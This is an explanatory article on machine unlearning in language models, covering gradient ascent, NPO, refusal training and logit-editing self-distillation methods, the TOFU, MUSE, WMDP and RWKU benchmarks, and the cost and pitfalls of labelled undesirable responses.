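# Unlearning in language models without labelled undesirable responses

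## What is a labelled bad answer, and how do unlearning methods use it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen part of its training data. With large language models, that part is usually personal information, copyrighted text, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch would work, but it takes far too much compute for a large model, so researchers look for less intensive ways to update the existing one. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace some of the demand for unlearning to legal rules such as Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request the erasure of their personal data.

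Most unlearning methods use labelled bad answers, also called undesirable responses. These are answers containing the unwanted content that someone has written or copied out. Training then makes those answers less likely. Newer methods try to work without them.

### One question, before and after

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. They then fine-tuned existing language models (trained them a little further) on all 4,000 pairs, after which the models could answer most of the questions. Because Montenegro is fictional, the models could not have learned Montenegro's genre anywhere else.

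Suppose a model should forget a particular author. The question-answer pairs about her make up the forget set, the data that defines what to remove. The pairs about authors the model should still remember make up the retain set. Forget sets can also take other forms, such as plain text or questions alone. The usual standard of success is the retrained model, which went through the same training without the forget set.

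A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and the result is the next-token distribution. Here is an invented example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, for the word that follows "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of":

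| Next token | Logit, original model | Probability, original model | Probability, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 4 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Romance | 2 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Mystery | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Fantasy | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The retrained model has never heard of Montenegro, so it guesses. To express how far apart the two columns of probabilities are, researchers mostly use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

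$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. In the example, it is about 0.75 with the retrained model as P and the original as Q, and about 0.70 with the two swapped. The order matters because the sum increases most when Q assigns low probability to something P assigns high probability.

Ren and colleagues define unlearning as finding, among all the output distributions an algorithm can reach, the one closest to the retrained model's. By this definition, the right probability for "Historical" in the table after unlearning is 0.25, and a model that gives it zero has lowered it too far. Someone who knew how the unlearning worked could even infer the fact, because the model would avoid only the correct genre.

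In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) explicitly say that they do not aim to match the standard, a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. They want the outputs to differ as much as possible from the undesirable ones, which is reasonable when the content is abuse rather than a person's biography. Experimenters' choice between these two goals explains much of the disagreement over which method works.

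### Four kinds of annotation

Whoever wants Montenegro forgotten might have to supply up to four things:

| Annotation | In the example |
|---|---|
| Query | The question about her genre |
| Undesirable response | A sentence stating that she writes historical fiction |
| Replacement response | "I do not know the answer" |
| Marks on sensitive words | A label on "Historical Fiction" inside the undesirable response |

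Plain text, such as a chapter of a novel, has no question attached, but it serves as an undesirable response when a method lowers the probability of its exact words. A method that trains on the original documents therefore still needs an undesirable response, whatever its loss function.

The marks are added to an undesirable response and never replace it. They are useful because most of the words in a forget-set answer don't need to be forgotten. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) gives the example of a question about Stephen King's first published novel. In a full-sentence answer, only "Carrie" states the fact to remove. A method that suppresses the whole sentence also suppresses "first published novel is", which the model has to produce in other answers.

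Both people and models have marked the unwanted parts of answers. For *Decouple to Forget* (2026), human annotators highlighted names, dates and similar details that appear in the answer but not in the question. Two annotators independently marked part of the data, and a senior researcher settled their differences. *Selective Forgetting* (2024) describes two cheaper methods. One picks out words to which a language model gives low probability, and the other asks ChatGPT to mark the sensitive passages after seeing a few examples. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), Zhou, Zytko and colleagues tried both ChatGPT-4 and DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks. They hid each word of the answer in turn and classed it as general if DistilBERT guessed it from the rest, and as unwanted if it didn't.

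How much the marks help is not fully settled. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, found that true token labels substantially improve the balance between forgetting and keeping, but that such labels are unavailable or very costly in practice. Zhou and colleagues added ChatGPT's marks to an existing method (NPO, described below), and the model's general performance still fell by 74%. Their measurements suggest this happened because the general words in the same sentences also became less likely, even though the training loss covered only the unwanted words. They had to add a second loss term that trains on the general words directly, and even that did not stop the decline. The damage therefore depends on how a method trains against the marked words, as well as on which words are marked.

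### Gradient ascent

Yao and colleagues were among the first to treat unlearning in large language models as a problem of its own. They assumed access to a forget set of prompts paired with undesirable outputs, but not to examples of good answers. They saw this as an advantage, arguing that negative examples are easy to collect.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ by gradient descent, in small steps that raise the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent takes the same steps backwards. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer y after query x (the product of its token probabilities), then the loss to minimise is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all the pairs in the forget set $D_f$.

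In the Montenegro example, each step makes the sentence about historical fiction less likely. The undesirable response is y in the formula, so the formula can't be computed without it.

Yao and colleagues added two more terms. One trains the model to give random, unrelated answers to the forget-set prompts. The other keeps the model close to its original behaviour on normal data by penalising the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions. They chose this term because they had found that continuing to train on normal answers did not protect normal behaviour well enough.

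Yao and colleagues tested the method on harmful questions and answers with three models. The share of harmful replies fell from 47% to 1% for OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, and from 54% to 2% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The reduction held on harmful questions outside the forget set, where the shares were 3% and 1%. But the replies were mostly whitespace or nonsense. In OPT-1.3B, the share of distinct tokens in a reply dropped from 0.787 to 0.118. Training on random answers raised it to 0.832, though with 6% harmful replies, but did not fix the problem in the two larger models. They did not count gibberish as a defect, arguing that without examples of good answers, a harmless answer is the best one can expect. That may be fair, but a classifier judged the harmfulness, and it would rate a blank reply as harmless.

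Gradient ascent is also hard to stop at the right moment. In an early run without the extra terms, the loss on the harmful samples had climbed past 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches it produced only whitespace, and its answers to normal questions had also become nonsense.

This is partly because of how the gradient behaves. For a single token with probability p, the slope of log p with respect to that token's own logit is 1 − p. The push on the logit of "Historical" is therefore 0.19 when its probability is 0.81, and 0.99 once its probability has fallen to 0.01. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers the model has almost stopped giving, and because log p has no lower limit, it never reaches a point where it would stop. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) named the result catastrophic collapse.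 The model drifts further from its starting point at every step, and forgetting improves for a short while before everything gets worse together.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues found their repair in a method for a different purpose. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on human preferences. Each example consists of a query, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (w for "win", l for "lose"), and the loss is

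$$L_{DPO}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l\right)\right]$$

Here $r_w$ is the preferred answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under $\pi_{ref}$, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The same ratio for the rejected answer is $r_l$. The function σ is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how soon the training updates shrink. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the frozen copy and the rejected one loses it. One can use DPO unchanged for unlearning, with "I do not know" as the preferred answer and historical fiction as the rejected one, but somebody has to supply both answers.

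A forget set contains only rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore struck out the preferred term, changed the constant in front, and called what was left Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO. If r is the ratio of the answer's present probability to its original one, the loss simplifies to

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

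The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the previous method times a weight W for each example:

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start r is 1 and so is W, and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes unlikely, the weight shrinks:

| Ratio r | W with β = 1 | W with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
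| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 |

The brake works on full sentences even with β at 0.1, a common choice, although it looks weak in the right-hand column. This is because r compares whole answers, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a ten-token answer becomes ten times less likely, r is already 10⁻¹⁰. On a one-token answer, NPO with β at 0.1 stays close to gradient ascent for a long time. As β approaches zero, the two methods become identical.

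Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, the model's distance from the original grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. This setting is much simpler than a language model, so the theorem supports the intuition but guarantees nothing about language models.

NPO drops the preferred answer from DPO but keeps the undesirable response, y. It depends on y as much as gradient ascent does.

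Refusal training instead keeps the query, discards the undesirable response, and trains the model in the ordinary way to give a replacement. Maini and colleagues drew theirs from 100 variants of "I do not know the answer". Training is more stable this way because it doesn't use gradient ascent. However, refusals spread to other questions. Zhang and colleagues saw such models say they did not know the answers to common-sense questions. A retrained model would also guess a genre when asked the question about Montenegro, rather than refuse to answer.

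### What each method needs

Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, drew up a comparison of the forget data that seven methods require. In the terms used here it looks like this:

| Method | Query | Undesirable response | Replacement response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | yes | yes | no |
| NPO | yes | yes | no |
| SimNPO | yes | yes | no |
| RMU | yes | yes | no |
| FLAT | yes | yes | yes |
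| Refusal training | yes | no | yes |
| DUET | yes | no | no |

SimNPO is NPO without the frozen copy. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text and keeps them roughly unchanged on other text. FLAT trains on the contrast between the undesirable answer and a template refusal. Zhong and colleagues' own method, DUET, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is prompted to act as if it had unlearned the topic.

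The comparison omits DPO, which would have a "yes" in every column. It also has no column for marks on sensitive words or for retain data, although DUET got its best results with 100 retain examples. The "yes" under "Query" applies only loosely to gradient ascent and RMU, because both also run on plain documents. Even where a method has a "no", someone may have handled the unwanted text. Zhong and colleagues, for example, had a language model write DUET's questions from the original forget set. Of the seven methods compared, five train on the undesirable response, and one of the other two needs a replacement for it.

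### The benchmarks and their scores

Four benchmarks account for much of the evidence about these methods. They differ in what they supply as well as in what they measure.

Montenegro belongs to the TOFU data set, which supplies full questions and answers. The usual tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 of its 200 authors. A score called model utility measures how well the model does everything else, combining nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues used a harmonic mean, so one very low measurement makes the whole score low.

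TOFU's other score, forget quality, is based on a truth ratio. For each forgotten question, Maini and colleagues compare a paraphrase of the true answer with five false answers, such as that Montenegro is a romance writer. The truth ratio is the average probability of the false answers divided by the probability of the paraphrase, with an adjustment for length. If the model gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.60 and the false answers an average of 0.06, the ratio is 0.1, and the model evidently still has the fact. A model never trained on facts about her might give 0.30 and 0.27, a ratio of 0.9. Maini and colleagues collect these ratios over the whole forget set for both the unlearned model and a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. They then apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the resulting p-value is the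 forget quality. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models at the usual threshold, and Zhang and colleagues count that as meaningful forgetting. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, the p-value without unlearning was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Because the comparison is with a retrained model, a method that overshoots also scores lower. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. With 20 authors to forget, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that stayed above 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility. But a high p-value means only that one test on one statistic found no difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Researchers still use the score, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal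 Projections* (2026) computes it over a whole series of deletion requests, so a method scores lower when earlier deletions resurface.

MUSE, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), supplies plain text to forget, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. VerbMem measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original wording, and KnowMem measures how well the model answers questions about the content. On the forget set, lower is better for both. PrivLeak measures whether an outsider could tell that the text was once in the training data. It should be near zero, because an unusually high loss on a text can reveal this just as a low loss can. Seven of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried, including NPO, showed severe privacy leakage.

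WMDP, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), consists of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by experts as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. (Li, Pan and colleagues count 4,157 questions; Zhong and colleagues give 3,668.) After unlearning, accuracy should fall towards 25%, the level of guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, should hold. Both scores are needed because a model that has stopped working also scores near 25% on WMDP. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent did this to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell from 63.7% to 24.7% on the biology questions and from 58.1% to 25.3% on MMLU. The forget set is again text, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it that way, with WMDP's papers and documents to forget and Wikipedia text to retain.

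RWKU, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), uses 200 famous people as the targets to be forgotten. It has 13,131 probes of the forgotten knowledge, including nearly 7,000 adversarial ones that try to trick the model into answering, and another 11,379 probes of neighbouring facts that the model should retain. Fill-in-the-blank probes of the forgotten knowledge are scored by the overlap between the model's words and the true answer, so lower is better. For training, RWKU supplies only the person's name and the original model, with no text to forget or retain. Gradient ascent and NPO both need text to forget, so to test them, Jin and colleagues had the original model write about each person and used its output as the forget set.

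## Why are labelled bad answers costly, missing or misleading?

Yao and colleagues based their case for unlearning on the view that bad answers cost less to collect than good ones. They compared unlearning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make a model's replies more acceptable, which requires people to write good answers. Bad answers, they argued, can come from user reports and from red teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into misbehaving. Much of red teaming can be automated, because a model without safety training readily produces bad answers.

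They also argued that a user who gets one harmful reply among hundreds of good ones may stop trusting the model at once, so a developer with a small budget should stop the harmful replies first, even if the model gives nothing useful in their place. In their experiments, unlearning achieved better alignment than RLHF with 2% of the computing time.

The argument is convincing for harmful replies, mainly because one example can stand in for another. A developer who lacks one particular insult can use a different one. The examples only have to represent harmfulness in general, so they don't have to come from the model or its training data. The effect of unlearning them then has to carry over to similar cases, as it did when Yao and colleagues tried new harmful questions.

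A private fact has no such substitutes. If a model should forget where a certain person lives, the undesirable response has to be that person's address, which somebody must obtain and put in the training data. Yao and colleagues list privacy among the uses of unlearning, but they tested harmful replies, copyrighted text and false statements. They claim only that bad answers are cheaper than good ones, which leaves open whether a method could work without either.

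### Expert labour and legal limits

Hazardous knowledge is expensive to label because few people can do it. Li and colleagues report that the 4,157 questions of WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 each. That is the cost of multiple-choice test questions, not bad answers, but it gives an idea of what expert work costs. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions that the attacker would encounter. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. User reports are a poor substitute because an ordinary user can't tell whether a reply about viral genetics is correct or dangerous.

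The experts also had to decide what a model should keep. Li and colleagues focused on knowledge that mostly helps attackers, because a model that forgets biosafety procedures is less useful to people who protect others.

Li and colleagues deliberately left the most dangerous answers out of the WMDP benchmark because collecting them would itself help attackers. They also removed material covered by US export controls. The remaining questions cover knowledge one step away from the real hazard. For example, research on making pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses, and they expect unlearning the first to remove much of the second. This approach depends on forgetting spreading from the labelled material to the unlabelled. Li and colleagues report that models with lower WMDP scores are also less capable of malicious use, but the public questions can't be used to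 confirm this for the knowledge that was deliberately left out.

With personal data, the problem is more often getting access to it. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) point out that retain data can usually come from public text, while forget data is often private, rare or legally regulated. Researchers who can't get the original data sometimes use public text on the same subject, which may omit things the model has learned and include things it hasn't. Forget data can also go out of date as developers update the model.

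Even a company that holds the data may have reasons not to train on it. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing, a principle known as data minimisation. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* that training on private information to remove it contradicts the principle of minimising its use. Gradient ascent uses the same private text repeatedly, and someone has to store that text until training ends.

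The company could reply that this last use of the private text is necessary to carry out the deletion. That reply seems reasonable if no other method works, but it would be weaker if a model could forget without the text. Scholten and colleagues propose such a method, which trains the model on its own sampled answers. They also point out that a developer may find an output that should be removed but not know which training documents caused it.

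Finer labels take even more work. The annotators for *Decouple to Forget* marked 1,739 sensitive passages in 400 question-answer pairs from TOFU, more than four per pair. They marked another 1,648 in 400 pairs from KnowUnDo, a second set of privacy questions. One TOFU question already states an author's birthplace, date of birth and genre and asks for the author's name, so only the name is marked. In another question, the birthplace might need to be hidden, so the annotators had to judge each pair separately. They also needed a trial round to agree on aliases, paraphrases and partial mentions.

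A model can do much of this work. When the researchers repeated the extraction with GPT-4.1-mini, it reproduced 1,628 of the 1,739 passages exactly. Short, invented biographies are probably an easy case, though, and mistakes matter because the researchers' own unlearning method relies on the marks. They tested the method with faulty marks, using a score called the knowledge forget rate, which measures how well the model suppresses the targeted facts and is 1 at best. With the original marks, the score was 0.89. When they moved the marks to harmless words, it fell to 0.78, because the training then edited the wrong part of the answer. When they widened each mark by five tokens, it rose to 0.93, but the relevance of the answers fell from 4.20 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

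### Requests that don't match the model's memory

In TOFU, the experimenter knows exactly what the model has learned. A person who asks a company to delete their data knows their own address and employer, but can't see which of these the model has memorised. Their request may therefore omit facts that the model has learned, or include facts that it hasn't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this forget-set misalignment in *Confess What You Know*.

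Kim and colleagues created both situations on purpose. They chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors and took 15 question-answer pairs about each, of which the model learned ten. One deletion request covered five of those ten and left out the other five. A second request covered the same five and added the five pairs that the model had never seen. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on each request and measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answers:

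| Facts | Before unlearning | After the incomplete request | After adding never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After the incomplete request, the omitted facts had dropped to 0.624, but facts about other authors, which nobody wanted to remove, had dropped almost as far. Kim and colleagues conclude that the omitted facts became less likely only because the whole model got worse. So someone who asks a company to delete their address can't count on the model forgetting their employer too.

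The never-learned facts barely helped the model forget the requested ones, which went from 0.312 to 0.292, but they did a lot of harm elsewhere. The probability of facts about other authors fell from 0.658 to 0.412. The harm looks smaller in the answers the model wrote. Kim and colleagues measured how closely these matched the correct answers using an overlap score called ROUGE-L, which for other authors was 0.640 after the first request and 0.609 after the second.

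A short calculation helps to explain both results. One step of gradient ascent moves the parameters by $\eta g_F$, where $g_F$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set F and η is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on any other data D then changes by

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta \,\langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of two gradients, which is large and positive when they point in similar directions. If it is near zero, the step has little effect on D. Kim and colleagues computed these products at every step. The gradient for the requested facts overlapped with the gradient for the omitted facts about as much as with the gradient for other authors, so the updates did not specifically target the omitted facts.

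The gradient for never-learned facts overlapped with the gradient for other authors far more than the gradient for learned facts did. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that when the model never learned a fact, the update has nothing specific to change, as it would for a learned fact, so it disturbs parameters that the model also uses for other answers.

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on unlikely answers, so a fact the model never learned gets close to the strongest possible push from the first step. NPO would start out no better, because its first step is the same.

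Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger forget sets, which they generated automatically in three ways. The loss on retain data rose by 0.11 for the set with 54% never-learned material, by 0.31 for the set with 68%, and by 3.53 for the set with 91%. The sets differ in other respects too, so the percentages may not account for the whole difference. Kim and colleagues' own remedy is to ask the model what it knows before anyone decides what to delete, but even this produced the set with 54% never-learned material.

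The controlled experiment used plain gradient ascent, without training on retain data to protect the other authors. Adding that training would probably reduce the damage, but it would be less likely to help with the omitted facts, because nothing in the forget set refers to them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, found more reassuringly that unlearning can tolerate some damage to the forget set. They hid randomly chosen tokens in each document of WMDP's forget set, trained the model Zephyr-7B on the damaged documents with NPO and RMU, and tested it on the usual questions. Unlearning worked about as well as with the intact documents until they had hidden roughly 30% of the tokens, and beyond that it became noticeably weaker.

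Wang and colleagues also told the model to rewrite each document before unlearning while preserving its meaning. In another version, the rewriting model added a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that lets its owner recognise the text later. Neither change made much difference. They suggest that the words that matter most for forgetting survive these changes, so the text still conveys the meaning that training depends on.

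I don't think these results conflict with Kim and colleagues'.

The two groups damaged the forget set in different ways. Wang and colleagues' documents still covered the right subject. A hazardous topic is likely to come up in many of them, so a word missing from one may well appear in another. Kim and colleagues left out whole facts. If someone hides 30% of the tokens in the only sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the hidden tokens may include "historical fiction", which leaves nothing in the sentence to forget. Poor wording seems to harm unlearning much less than the wrong facts do.

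This also somewhat weakens the argument about cost, at least for broad subjects, because fragments or summaries of hazardous documents may be enough for a developer who has nothing else.

### Damage from training against a named answer

A label can be correct and complete and still cause trouble, because it contains one wording of a fact and the model may know others. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities to the first word of Montenegro's genre, and that training removes "Historical" without changing the other logits (the numbers are invented):

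| Next token | Before | After removing "Historical" |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.80 | 0 |
| Period | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Romance | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the other two tokens share the missing 0.80 in proportion to what they already had. The probability of "period" rises from 0.15 to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The model will now usually answer "period fiction", which gives the reader the same information.

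Gradient ascent makes this slightly worse. Each step lowers the logit of "Historical" and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. The logit of "Period" therefore rises three times as much as that of "Romance" at the first step, and the probability of "Period" ends up above 0.75.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that lowering the probability of one token doesn't guarantee a more uncertain model. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example it falls from 0.61 to 0.56, so the model has become a little more certain. The example shows only what can happen, because tokens in a real language model share parameters, and training against "Historical" may also make "Period" less likely.

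That kind of spread causes a different problem when it reaches words the model needs elsewhere. In Scholten and colleagues' example, a model that should forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to write "carpenter" in other contexts. To test this, they unlearned part of TOFU with NPO and compared the result with a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. They ran both models on 100 Wikipedia passages and looked at tokens that also occur in the forget set.

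On average, the NPO model gave these tokens a probability 0.12 lower than the comparison model did, and quite a few fell from near 1 to 0. Most of these tokens are ordinary words, so this is a loss of general ability and has little to do with the authors. Zhou and colleagues had seen general words become less likely within the forget-set sentences, and here this also happened in text on unrelated subjects. With Scholten and colleagues' own method, the differences were small and centred on zero.

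Their second test was whether suppressing an answer can reveal it. They turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and rephrased the correct answers so that they no longer matched the training text. They scored each option by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then simulated an attacker who always picks the least likely option. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For NPO, the attacker was right much more often on questions where one option had a very low probability, because that option was frequently the correct answer. Scholten and colleagues' method showed no such pattern.

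Scholten and colleagues call this first evidence of such a leak, but the evidence is limited. Both tests used a small model, Phi-1.5, and a single training run, and the researchers compared their method only with NPO. The whole test also had only 84 questions, and the leak was concentrated in some of them.

Training against labelled answers doesn't always do this much damage. *Decouple to Forget* also treats the original answer as a rejected response, but it concentrates training on the words marked as sensitive and gives the model a replacement that keeps the rest of the sentence. On TOFU, its knowledge retain rate, which measures how well the model keeps the facts it should, was 0.92, compared with 0.94 before unlearning and 0.50 for NPO. Part of the gap between the methods may come from NPO's learning rate, which was 100 times higher. On KnowUnDo, where NPO's learning rate was only about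 three times higher, the rates were 0.88 for *Decouple to Forget* and 0.38 for NPO, although NPO also trained for ten passes through the data instead of two. The better results required a query, an undesirable response, marks on the sensitive words and a replacement response written by GPT-4o for every fact to be forgotten.

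## Can the model's own token probabilities show what to forget?

Replacement responses like the ones GPT-4o wrote for *Decouple to Forget* may not be necessary, because a language model already assigns probabilities to alternatives for every word it produces. In the Montenegro example, "Romance" is the second most likely word after "Historical". Lowering the probability of "Historical" and rescaling those of the other tokens produces a new next-token distribution, which the model can be trained to match. Researchers call this self-distillation because the teacher is the same model with its predictions edited.

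Most of these methods work without replacement responses or labels on sensitive words. They still need the text that the model should forget, because it determines which token's probability to lower at each position.

### Generic predictions

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. For every token in the books, they estimated what a model that had never read them would predict next, which they called the generic prediction.

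"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" rejects gradient ascent because it also damages the model's grasp of ordinary language, such as how to continue "Hello. My name is". Lowering the probability of "Ron" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" also makes the model switch to "Hermione".

Eldan and Russinovich had no model that had never read the books, so they approximated one. They first trained the original model further on the books, which gave them a "reinforced" model that brings up Harry Potter even when the prompt barely hints at it. Words whose logits rise in the reinforced model probably come from the books, and this formula lowers them:

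$$z_{generic} = z_{base} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{reinforced} - z_{base})$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers only the logits that have risen. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. If the logit of "Ron" rises from 10 to 12, its generic value is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, which puts it below a word whose logit stays at 6.

This doesn't work when the original model already predicts the books' text with near certainty. "Ron" may be so probable in both models that its probability hardly rises. The reinforced model may also give "Hermione" a higher probability in a particular scene, and then the formula lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" on top. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books, with an ordinary substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They put about 1,500 substitutes into the text, used the original model to predict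 each next word, and corrected these predictions with the reinforced model. They then trained the model to predict the top-ranked word from the unaltered text. The method therefore still relied on GPT-4 to mark sensitive words and supply replacements.

After 120 training steps, a score for how much the model's completions revealed about the books had dropped from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 0.577 to 0.557. The reinforced model alone failed on basic prompts such as the one about best friends. The dictionary alone could match the low score, but it reduced HellaSwag accuracy further, to 0.54.

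Eldan and Russinovich released the model so that others could attack it. They had already found leaks themselves, including the term "Mudblood", the books' insult for people with non-magical parents. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a later check, concluded that removing Harry Potter is harder than they had reported.

### Lowering one logit

In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) use neither the reinforced model nor the dictionary. They point out that a model trained to memorise the forget set is a risk because it contains the data meant to be removed. UNDIAL takes the original model's logits at each position of the forget text, subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, and applies softmax. The student model learns to match the resulting fixed distribution by minimising cross-entropy, which here is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence.

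With UNDIAL, someone has to choose γ. Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, removed that choice by setting the token's probability to 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If k is the token to forget, its new logit is

$$\tilde z_k = \log \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} e^{z_i}}{V - 1}$$

The other logits stay the same, so the remaining probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. This is equivalent to UNDIAL with a different γ at each position.

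In the Montenegro example, the logits are 4, 2, 1 and 1. UNDIAL with γ at 2 lowers the first of them to 2. Unilogit adds up the exponentials of the other three (7.39 + 2.72 + 2.72 = 12.83), divides by 3 and takes the logarithm, which gives 1.45. Softmax then produces these targets:

| Next token | Original | UNDIAL, γ = 2 | UNDIAL, γ = 10 | Unilogit | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
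| Romance | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Mystery | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Fantasy | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from retrained | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.59 | 0.02 | 0 |

With γ at 10, UNDIAL's target is further from the retrained model than the original model is, because it gives almost no probability to a genre that a model would often pick by guessing. Unilogit's target comes closest, but it looks better here than it would with a realistic vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so 1/V would be about 0.00003, and Unilogit's target would look much like UNDIAL's at γ = 10. Whether a model that has forgotten a fact should give the true answer so little probability is a separate question.

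Both methods are easier to stop than gradient ascent. When a model minimises cross-entropy against a target, the push on a token's logit is p − q, its present probability minus its target probability. With γ at 2, the push on "Historical" starts at 0.81 − 0.37 = 0.44 and fades to zero as the word approaches its target, whereas under gradient ascent it would keep growing. Unilogit minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, with the student's distribution as P, but its push also vanishes at the target. (Distribution Preference Optimization, a related method, adds a second edited distribution for the model to move away from.)

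Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on passages that GPT-Neo, a family of small language models, is known to have memorised. In the 125-million-parameter model, setting γ to 10 reduced a measure of how much of the passages an attacker could extract from 0.202 to 0.019. MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.718 to 0.450. That is a substantial loss, but NPO's was much larger, with MAUVE at 0.026 when extraction was 0.038. With milder settings that roughly halved extraction, the two methods did about equally well. Raising γ from 10 to 30 changed little, probably because the token's probability was already close to zero.

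UNDIAL computes its targets once, from the original model. Vasilev and colleagues' method, Unilogit, recomputes its targets at every step from the model in training, on the assumption that this model is moving towards the retrained one. They checked this on 100 forget-set samples from MUSE's news articles. Unilogit's targets ended up closer to the retrained model's predictions than the original model's predictions were, but UNDIAL's did not.

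Unilogit's gain in forgetting on MUSE was modest. The model's score on questions about the articles it was meant to forget fell from 63.3 to 52.4 after Unilogit, compared with 56.0 after UNDIAL and 59.4 after NPO. The retrained model scored 33.9. Utility was similar for all three methods. PrivLeak was −99.8 before and after Unilogit, far from the ideal of zero.

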